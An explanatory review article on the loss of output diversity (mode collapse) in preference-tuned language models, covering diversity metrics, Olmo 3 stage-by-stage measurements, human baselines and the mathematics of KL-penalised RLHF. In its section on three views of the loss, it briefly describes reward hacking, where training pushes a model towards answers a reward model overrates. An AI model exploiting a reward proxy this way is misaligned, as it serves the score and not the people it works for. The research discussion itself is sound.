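# Loss of output diversity in preference-tuned language models: misalignment or a separate harm?

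## What does it mean for a model to lose output diversity, and why is its status disputed?

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers vary when people give it the same or similar requests many times. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually have less of it than the models their developers built them from. Researchers widely accept this, but they dispute whether the loss is a fault in training, something people want, or a wrong done to people with uncommon tastes and opinions.

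In a hypothetical case, a thousand parents each ask an assistant for a bedtime story, and each gets a good one that is kind, well paced and the right length. But in nearly all of the stories, a girl called Elara finds a lighthouse with a dead lamp and relights it with the help of the old keeper. No parent can tell from a single copy that the stories are so similar.

The case is invented, but it is close to what has been observed. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent each of five short versions of the request "write a story" 1,000 times to each of four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of just eleven words appeared in 88.3% of them. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and a character called Elias in 26.5%, and 56% of the stories from Anthropic's model had the same title, "The Lighthouse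 Keeper's Secret". "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

### From base model to assistant

To make an assistant, developers start with a base model, which they train only to predict how a text continues. Given the opening of a bedtime story, a base model may continue it in any way its training text makes likely, including ways that are dull, incoherent or unsuitable for a child. All later training is called post-training. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference tuning, in which it learns from judgements of which of two answers is better. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic.

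Preference tuning matters most to the dispute. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use comparisons between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the assistant to give answers that score higher. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the assistant to the comparisons without a separate reward model. To limit how far training changes the assistant, developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalises differences between its output probabilities and those of a reference model, typically the assistant as it stood before this stage. The weaker the penalty, the further the assistant can move from the reference model's spread of answers towards whichever answers score highest.

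Some narrowing is "the intended effect", as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) write in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, because developers want good behaviour to be reliable and bad behaviour rare. But the same pressure makes legitimate alternatives less likely. It can turn a small gap in score into a large gap in probability, because the best solution to the training problem multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its score. The lighthouse stories fit this pattern. Hamilton and Mimno searched the post-training data of the Allen Institute's model and found 78,958 stories, only 3,053 of which contained any of the eleven words. They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the safest stories, but they left that for others to test.

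A raw count of variety does not distinguish removing bad answers from losing good ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model family, from base model to finished assistant. On prompts for fiction, sixteen answers from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, while sixteen from either of two finished assistants amounted to about 2.6. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the judge compared only two stories at a time, so its verdicts could not reflect how similar each assistant's stories were to one another. This concentration on one or a few of the many acceptable answers is known as mode collapse.

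### Where variety can shrink, and in what

The example of the thousand parents shows the narrowest case, in which variety shrinks among answers to the same prompt. Variety can also shrink across prompts. One parent might ask for a story about pirates and another for a story about a new baby, and both get a lonely child, a wise old helper and the same lesson. Karouzos and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kirk and colleagues that found RLHF reduced both kinds of variety.

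A parent who is tired of Elara may not get much more variety from another company's assistant. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories from ten models with stories by people on a Reddit writing forum, and found that the models' stories were consistently more similar to one another than the human ones were. The leading models converged on a generic narrative that is close to individual human stories but lacks the range of human authors as a group. The pattern also appears outside English. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which novels by popular Chinese models kept returning to a plot where a hero sets out, conquers an enemy and triumphs.

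Two experiments summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) suggest that the loss of diversity extends to texts people write with an assistant's help. Doshi and Hauser found that AI assistance could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Padmakumar and He found that writing with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, made the essays' content less diverse.

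Diversity can fall in one of these places without falling in the others. If each company's assistant always told the same story, but that story differed between companies, each parent would hear the same story repeatedly while the culture kept some variety. If all the assistants drew at random from the same hundred plots, the culture would lose variety, but a parent might not notice for months. These losses are different from the degradation that occurs when developers train new models on the output of older ones and the rarer kinds of text gradually disappear.

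It also matters whether style, opinion or creative substance has become uniform. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, includes two examples of uniform style, the recognisable cadence that users call "ChatGPTese" and the habit of turning unrhymed verse into rhyme. For opinion, Dierking and colleagues use the term default collapse for an assistant that keeps to one perspective when the user has specified none, and steerability loss for a decline in its ability to take up another perspective on request. An assistant can have either problem without the other. Creative substance means plots, characters and settings, and it can become more uniform even as style becomes more varied. In one of the Olmo 3 assistants that Karouzos and colleagues studied, stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in meaning.

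Sameness is not always a loss. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight types by the kind of variety a user would find meaningful. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer every time. A mathematics problem should get the same result, though the methods may differ. Responses to a request for a riddle can vary in their creative elements, and responses to a request for advice can take different points of view. The dispute is about requests like these last two, which have many acceptable answers.

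### Three views of the loss

One view is that the narrowing comes from proxy exploitation. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and training can raise its scores in ways that do not serve the people whose judgement it imitates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, calls this failure reward hacking and defines it as training that pushes the assistant towards answers with high predicted reward but no correspondingly high true utility. Perhaps the reward model overrates a soothing tone and an aged mentor, and the lighthouse story has both. If so, parents who saw fifty of the stories side by side should reject the result, and a more accurate reward model should restore much of the variety.

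Others think that training has given people what they prefer. On this view, which can be called faithful reflection, raters chose stories like Elara's because they liked them, and parents like them too. If so, people shown the whole output would still keep the narrower assistant, and a perfect reward model would not remove the narrowing. Developers' conduct lends this view some support. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, post-training often greatly improves the default answer, while the loss of diversity shows only across the whole body of output, and companies have apparently treated it as desirable or as a minor nuisance. But this is weak evidence about users, because it fits just as well with companies never having looked.

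The third position, pluralism failure, concerns which people the model fails to serve. Suppose 700 of the parents would pick the lighthouse story over anything else, and 300 would rather have trickster tales in which nobody learns a lesson. An assistant that always tells the lighthouse story pleases most parents but fails the same 300 every night. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum et al., 2025) proves that when groups' preferences conflict, preference learning with a KL penalty can give the majority's choice a probability far above its share of support in the population. This view predicts that average satisfaction will be high, that dissatisfaction will be concentrated in particular groups, and that measuring the average more accurately will not help. Its supporters still have to say whether fair treatment would mean one answer that covers several views,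 an assistant that adopts a view on request, or answers in proportion to the population's views.

Faithful reflection and pluralism failure are compatible, since training could deliver exactly what most people want and wrong the rest by doing so. Proxy exploitation is harder to establish than it looks, because an objective can be badly specified even when the model exploits no proxy. Suppose a reward model scores each story by exactly how much a parent would enjoy it. Training optimizes for the average score, and a thousand copies of the best story have a higher average than a thousand different stories, most of which must be slightly less good. Every score is correct, but the objective has no term for the collection as a whole, so it cannot account for a set-level preference such as a wish for five different story ideas.

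*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for reinforcement learning in general. It says that flawed rewards and reward hacking contribute to collapse, but that collapse persists under careful tuning because it follows from maximising expected reward. A survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), also distinguishes the two failures, tracing over-optimisation to errors in the proxy and mode collapse to weak regularisation (too small a KL penalty). Developers can easily miss such a collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no quality measure for single outputs will reveal it, because the outputs are good on the dimensions measured.

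If parents were dismayed by fifty lighthouse stories in a row, that alone would not show that training had exploited a proxy. Someone would also have to show that the stories, read one at a time, are worse than their scores indicate.

### Three standards of misalignment

Part of the disagreement is over what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that alignment is a relation between two things, and that researchers differ over both of them. Under one concept, a system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend. Under another, it is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or exacerbate undesirable trends in society, and they place complaints about homogenisation under this concept. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives a finer-grained list of things an AI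 system might be aligned with, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. For the loss of diversity, it is enough to ask whether it departs from the developer's intention, from users' preferences, or from what is good for the people affected.

If the developer wanted every parent to get a good story, the bedtime case is a success by the developer's own standard. A loss of diversity in opinions can fail that standard. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. A Claude model that gave only one side of such questions would depart from Anthropic's stated intention, even if each answer read well.

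It is less clear whether a model that loses diversity is misaligned with users' preferences, because the term covers several things. A parent who picks the lighthouse story over an alternative reveals a preference, which the assistant satisfies. By the seventh night, the same parent wants a story unlike the previous six. A parent who learned that 999 other children were hearing about Elara might or might not mind. That would be an informed preference, which comparisons between two stories do not record. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have much authority over what an AI system ought to do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats preferences in general as evidence of people's values, unsuitable as targets in themselves.

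The last standard also considers people who never used the assistant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider other people's preferences and well-being as well as the user's. In the bedtime case, the listener is a child who did not request the story. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the story was for a daughter or a son. Stories for sons used words of agency at a rate 8.5% higher and words of warmth and connection at a rate 6.7% lower. These are modest differences in vocabulary, and the study did not measure any effect on children. But if bedtime stories shape how children see social roles, the pattern would affect many children, and no parent could detect it from one story. Parents' satisfaction with the stories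 therefore would not settle whether the stories were good for their children.

Some researchers use the word misalignment this broadly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) applies it to what happens when homogeneous models do tasks on which people hold diverse values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model. If every harm counts as misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure, and no test could refute a claim that a system is misaligned. Großmann would have the target fixed in advance. By that standard, the assistant's lighthouse stories could narrow what a generation of children imagines while the assistant remained aligned with the goal its developer had set, but it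 would be misaligned by definition under the social concept that Jha and colleagues describe.

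## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training?

The size of the loss and, to a surprising extent, the stage of training that looks responsible depend on what a researcher counts as a different answer.

### Counting different answers

The simplest measures count word sequences. Suppose an assistant writes two one-line stories, "The keeper lit the lamp" and "The keeper lit the fire". Five of their eight pairs of adjacent words are distinct, so they score 5/8. If the second story were "An old man restored the beacon", all nine pairs would be distinct and the score would be 1, the maximum, although the plot would be the same. In practice, researchers average over sequences of one to five words. They also correct for length, because long texts repeat some sequences by chance. The corrected measure is called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD).

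Researchers compare meanings with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and the embeddings of unrelated texts have a similarity near 0. The mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of texts. For example, if two lighthouse stories have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and each has a similarity of 0.3 to a pirate story, the average over the three pairs is 0.5, so the mean embedding distance is also 0.5.

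A third measure detects contradiction, using a classifier that estimates how likely one sentence is to imply another, contradict it or do neither. For each pair of answers, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. They average this difference over all pairs and subtract the average from 1. The score is 0 if every answer implies every other, 1 if the answers are logically unrelated, and close to 2 for a pair such as "The keeper relit the lamp" and "The keeper never relit the lamp". These two sentences share nearly all their words, and an encoder may well place them close together.

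The Vendi score estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. The calculation divides a table of the similarities between all the answers by the number of answers and takes the eigenvalues of the result, which add up to 1 and behave like the shares of separate groups. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where λ stands for each eigenvalue. Two copies each of two unrelated stories give shares of 1/2 and 1/2, and a score of 2. Three copies of one story and one of the other give shares of 3/4 and 1/4, and a score of about 1.75. Sixteen answers can score anything from 1, if they are identical, to 16, if they have nothing in common. The Vendi score usually relies on the same embeddings as the mean distance, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

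The measures can move in opposite directions on the same texts. When Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from Olmo 3's base model with stories from its finished reasoning assistant, the word-based EAD score more than tripled, from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean embedding distance fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.54 to 0.20. The assistant's contradiction score was still 1.12, so its stories disagreed about what happened even as they grew closer in meaning. For a reader who wants a new story, the embedding distance matters more, since different adjectives or a different ending do not make a story new. None of the four measures accounts for the quality of the answers, whereas effective diversity counts only answers that meet a quality standard.

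### How RLHF came to be the suspect

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse owes much to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post by a researcher who writes as janus. The post compared davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had not in fact trained with RLHF. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% of its probability on a single next word. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

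Raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible next words more even, did little to restore diversity at 1.4 and produced incoherent text at 1.9. When janus rewrote parts of an answer by hand and let the model continue, the model usually produced almost the same ending.

*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the claim that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. janus had learned from several sources that it was not, and apologised for helping to spread the belief. In the comments, a reader pointed to OpenAI's newly published description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Another commenter asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, where those outputs came from. Leike answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base models, if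 any. The commenter noted that if an RLHF model had written the top-rated samples, RLHF might have created the narrow habits and fine-tuning might only have copied them. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because the company had not said how it trained the earlier models.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It reported that the preference for 97 was gone. Over a handful of prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones, meaning that it did not consistently spread its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The post argued that this was to be expected because the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model's entropy close to that of the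 model it started from, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

Commenters objected that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. One recalled an RLHF model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model might be as unpredictable as any other from word to word, and include wacky events, but still end every story with the wedding. The commenter compared it to a grandmaster who, against a weak opponent, has many good moves at every turn, all leading to a win. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole texts instead. The post's author had already tried that and given up because the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

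Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023, published at a conference in 2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF, with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For a second task, instruction following, they used models that other researchers had trained in a similar way. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and applied the word-sequence, embedding and contradiction measures. To test whether answers to different prompts resembled each other, they pooled one answer from each prompt and measured the pool's diversity.

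Kirk and colleagues found that, compared with SFT, RLHF substantially reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and, on some measures, reduced it less strongly across prompts. The RLHF models also coped better than the SFT models with inputs unlike their training data. The loss of variety is narrower than later citations suggest. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that it appeared in summarisation, and that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Their main comparison was between RLHF and SFT, so it gives little evidence of how much diversity SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, measured every step of a controlled pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training affect next-token diversity and whole-answer diversity differently.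 This difference may partly explain why the blog posts and the controlled study seemed to disagree.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss through a modern training pipeline using the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute publishes. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, fiction and contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and they collected 16 answers to each prompt.

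The versions belong to three lineages that share one base model. The Think models are reasoning models. They go through SFT on about 2.3 million worked examples from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Instruct models answer directly. They start from the SFT version of Think and train on 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, including three of OpenAI's GPT models, then go through their own DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model, without SFT or DPO, in six variants with different rewards.

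The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's mean embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up losing about the same amount of diversity. By the Vendi score, sixteen answers from the base model are equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, and sixteen from either final model to about 1.8. But nearly all of Think's loss happens at SFT, while a large part of Instruct's happens at DPO.

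Instruct's 38% loss is the result of two rounds of SFT, because Instruct starts from a version of Think rather than from the base model. That version had already lost 62%, so the second round raised diversity, restoring a median of 40% of what had been lost. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader mix of sources in Instruct's data. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways (Instruct's has no reasoning traces, for example), and no experiment varied only the number of sources.

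The averages also hide large differences between tasks in how much of the loss comes from DPO. Going by the study's scores for each task, DPO accounts for about 71% of the total loss in the Instruct lineage on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, and a similar share on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. On fiction its share is only about 15%. The mean distance between stories fell from 0.540 to 0.276 by the end of SFT, and DPO took it down to 0.225. DPO's share is also low, at about 14%, on PRISM, a set of prompts that touch on people's values. Arguments about lost diversity are mostly about stories and contested opinions, and on those tasks most of the direct loss came before any preference tuning.

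On grade-school mathematics, DPO made Instruct's answers slightly more varied. Reinforcement learning then removed 37% of the base model's diversity, probably because rewarding correct results favours whichever method succeeds most often.

To test whether the reasoning models' format was responsible, Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, by 18 percentage points on the grade-school problems and 32 on geometry, but variety did not recover. Fiction was a partial exception. The distance between stories rose from about 0.20 to 0.25, which was still less than half the base model's figure. The narrowing is in the model's weights, so a user cannot undo it by asking for a direct answer.

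RL-Zero, at 93%, may be a way to avoid the loss of diversity for some purposes. These models kept essentially all of the base model's variety in fiction, but their stories won only about half of the comparisons with the base model's, as one would expect from models that had received no reward for storytelling. On grade-school mathematics they reached 50–61% accuracy, against 93% for Think. On one set of open-ended instructions, three of the six variants kept only about half of the base model's variety. RL-Zero therefore shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much, but it does not show that a developer can train a model to write polished stories while keeping the base model's range.

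The study probably understates the losses because the researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison even, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. A lower temperature makes any model's output more repetitive, and the base model had the most variety to lose.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. For example, a base model might attempt a math problem sixteen times, solving it eight times by the same method and making a different mistake in each of the other eight. Training it to solve the problem by that method every time would sharply reduce diversity without losing anything of value.

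Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring the mean embedding distance among all sixteen answers and again among only the correct ones. The part of the drop that persists among correct answers is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors. Genuine narrowing accounted for less than 10% of the drop on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 38% on MBPP, another programming set. It accounted for 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, where prompts impose checkable constraints such as a length or a format.

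This partly settles a disagreement between researchers who regard the loss of diversity as harmful and those who regard it as quality control, since each view is accurate for some tasks. The largest share of genuine narrowing appeared on IFEval, whose prompts fix the form of an answer but often leave its content open, as a request for a story does. This suggests that genuine narrowing may be more common when the content is open.

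The shares can make the loss among correct answers sound bigger than it was, because there was little variety to lose. On the grade-school problems, the base model got about half of its sixteen attempts right, and those correct answers amounted to 1.7 different ones by the Vendi score. The finished assistants got about fifteen right, amounting to between 1.3 and 1.6. Even this small amount of variety was useful, because a common way to improve accuracy is to sample many solutions and take a majority vote, which helps only if the attempts are partly independent. Two Olmo 3 models had about the same accuracy in algebra, 49%, but the one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 percentage points from voting, while the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse, since the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

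Fiction has no correct answers, so the method cannot measure how much of the fall from 6.9 different stories to 2.6 came from removing bad ones. The judge's strong preference for the assistants' stories suggests that many of the base model's were poor, but not that they were poor because they were different. Base models become incoherent, repeat themselves and stop mid-story, and training could in principle fix all of that without making the plots more alike. To measure the loss of good stories, someone would have to grade them all first and then count the different plots among those that passed.

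### When every sample agrees

Low diversity can do harm even when the user wants a single answer. Some methods for detecting a model's mistakes sample several answers, group them by meaning, and treat disagreement as a sign that the model is guessing. These methods fail if the model gives the same answer every time, whether it is right or wrong.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, put the 790 questions of TruthfulQA to a Qwen3 model ten times each. Grouping the answers by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared put all ten in a single cluster for 40% of the questions, and grouping them by embeddings did so for 79%. For 322 questions, the answers formed several clusters by wording but only one by meaning, the same split that appeared in the Olmo 3 stories. On the questions with a single cluster, uncertainty estimates based on sampling were no better than chance at separating right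 answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rank the wrong answer as less certain exactly half the time. The entropy of the next-token probabilities within a single answer did a little better, at 60%.

The 79% figure is sensitive to the threshold for "same meaning", varying between 60% and 92% as the threshold varies between 0.80 and 0.90. When Liu had a classifier check 30 of the questions with a single embedding cluster, only 19% of the pairs of answers implied each other. Liu argues that implication is too strict a test, because two answers can both state that swallowed watermelon seeds are harmless while each adds a detail that the other lacks. That is reasonable, but the size of the effect then depends on a judgement about which details matter. Answer length also affects the results. On a sample of 50 questions, the share with a single cluster by wording fell from 32% when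 answers stopped at 40 tokens to 8% at 200 tokens. Liu also reports 33.5% for 200 questions at the longer length, which is hard to reconcile with the 8%.

Liu used 200 of the questions to compare base models with the assistants trained from them. The Qwen3 base model's answers fell into a single cluster on 1% of the questions, and the finished assistant's did on 28.5%. Qwen's developers have not released the versions in between, so Liu also tested Zephyr, an assistant built from the base model Mistral 7B. The rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse.

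That conclusion is too strong for the data, since the rise from 1.5% to 4% is a rise from three questions to eight. Zephyr's average number of clusters among the ten answers, which uses all 200 questions, fell from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and to 8.01 at DPO, about the same amount each time. Next-token entropy fell mostly at DPO, so how the loss divides between the two stages depends on the measure. In Liu's second pipeline, Tulu 3, the average number of clusters fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT but rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning, and only one question in 200 ended with a single cluster. The loss seen at DPO in Zephyr therefore does not occur in every pipeline.

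### People as the yardstick

A comparison with the base model assumes the base model had the right amount of variety, but it might have had too much or too little. Two studies used people as the standard instead.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether a language model could stand in for a population of experimental subjects. In one task, they had models simulate 150 subjects and name, twice for each subject, the colour most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". People's answers differed more from other people's than from their own second answers, by 15.8 on a scale of perceived colour difference, which suggests that people hold different associations and are not merely choosing at random. In the other task, they asked models questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and used a statistical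 model to estimate the probability that the simulated population held more than one concept of each animal or politician.

No model was as varied as people on the colours, and only a few models, all without preference tuning, were on the concepts. Preference-tuned models generally scored lower than their counterparts without it. The gap was about 0.08 on the probability of several concepts and about half a point on the colour scale, which is small next to the human score of 15.8. Much of the shortfall relative to people was already present in models without preference tuning. In the Gemma pair, the preference-tuned model was the more varied one at some temperatures.

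This study is also hard to use as evidence against human preferences, because only one of its five pairs of models involved human judgements, and the untuned model in that pair gave too many invalid answers to include in either task. All the complete pairs compare models before and after tuning on preferences from AI systems. The study is more useful for showing that random variation is a poor substitute for different points of view. Simulated subjects in the concept task agreed with one another no more often than people do, and sometimes less, but their disagreements did not form coherent groups. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) add in a plain-language summary, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, that unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased variety more than a description of a person did.

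*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, argues that models' answers can be too varied as well as too similar. It measures diversity by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, the collision probability is C(p) = Σ p(a)². If people split evenly between yes and no, their collision probability is 0.5. A model that answers yes nine times in ten has a collision probability of 0.82, which is 1.64 times the human figure. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

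On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, two Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, and two Qwen models were more varied, with the lowest ratio at 0.74. As Karouzos and colleagues' work helps show, the programming comparison is uneven, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from incorrect programs.

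The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the human answers, using plain SFT. Beyond roughly 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey, and on the programming problems the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. A short proof explains this by showing that, for a human distribution p and a model q, the gap between C(p) and C(q) is at most the square root of KL(p‖q), a measure of how badly the model predicts people's answers. SFT on people's answers trains the model to reduce this quantity, so with enough data its variety must approach theirs. With little data, the model can be either more or less varied than people, and one model that began close to the human level became much too uniform before it recovered.

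A ratio of 1 means only that the model's answers are as varied as the population's. A model that answered yes 90% of the time would have a ratio of 1 even if 90% of the population answered no. Still, the experiment shows that SFT does not inherently reduce a model's diversity, and that the effect depends on what the model learns to imitate.

### What preference tuning can be blamed for

That finding suggests another possible explanation for the 62% loss in the Think lineage. The models whose answers Think learned to imitate had already been through post-training, as had the GPT models behind part of Instruct's data. If those teachers had lost much of their variety, an SFT stage that copied them faithfully would produce a steep drop. The table would record that drop under SFT, even though preference tuning or reinforcement learning had caused it in the teachers. Commenters raised this possibility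 about text-davinci-002 in 2022, and it is still open. Alternatively, two teachers may be too few, however varied each one is. Testing these explanations would require fine-tuning one copy of a base model on human-written stories and another on stories from existing assistants, then putting both through the same preference tuning.

The order of the stages also affects how much of the loss is attributed to each. If SFT and DPO would each eliminate the same trickster tales on their own, the whole loss is attributed to whichever comes first, and the other appears harmless. Karouzos and colleagues offer a version of this explanation for Think, where DPO removed only 4%. They suggest that the preferred and rejected answers were already so alike that DPO had little contrast to learn from. The 4% is therefore a poor guide to what DPO would do to a model whose outputs were still diverse.

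The strongest evidence that preference tuning reduces diversity is still Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, which compared a model before and after RLHF and used human judgements. Much of the later evidence on DPO comes from models trained on AI-generated preferences, as with Zephyr and part of Instruct's data, so it is better evidence about the method than about human preferences. Together, the studies suggest that preference tuning directly causes a large loss of variety in summaries and, in some models, in factual answers. In Olmo 3, it directly caused only about a seventh of the total loss for stories and contested opinions. Nobody has yet measured how much of the rest was inherited from the preference tuning of older assistants.

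## Would training on accurate preferences still narrow the output?

Every real reward model makes mistakes, so experiments cannot easily show what preference tuning would do with accurate preferences, but the effect can be worked out mathematically. If each answer's score reflects raters' preferences exactly and training finds the best possible solution, a short formula gives the probability of every answer. Under that formula, the output still narrows in most cases, often drastically.

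### The best solution under a KL penalty

In RLHF, developers look for the assistant with the highest average score after subtracting the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

π(y) is the assistant's probability of giving answer y to a prompt, π₀(y) is the reference model's probability of giving it, R(y) is the answer's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the assistant's answers. It is zero when the two models have identical probabilities, and it grows as the assistant concentrates on answers the reference model seldom gives.

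To find the maximum, define a distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the score:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. When this expression replaces R(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

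The first term is the same for every assistant, and the second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise. π* is therefore the only optimum, and DPO has the same one.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that training with a KL penalty pulls the assistant towards a target distribution, π*, so whether a fully trained assistant gives varied answers depends on whether π* is varied. If π* is not varied, no improvement in the training algorithm can help.

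The same formula shows that, under a KL penalty, every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows an answer's probability to fall so low, to one in a trillion for example, that users would almost never see it.

### From preferences to odds

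The size of the effect depends on the scores. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If p is the chance that a rater prefers y to y′, then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(y) − R(y′))))

Solving for the gap gives R(y) − R(y′) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the preference odds. Dividing π*(y) by π*(y′) then removes Z and gives the odds of the two answers in the finished assistant:

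π*(y)/π*(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Preference tuning therefore raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent result and note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is typically between 10 and 100. The table shows the assistant's odds of giving the preferred answer when the reference model is equally likely to give either.

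| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 51/49 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60/40 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 80/20 | 4 to 1 | about a million to 1 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

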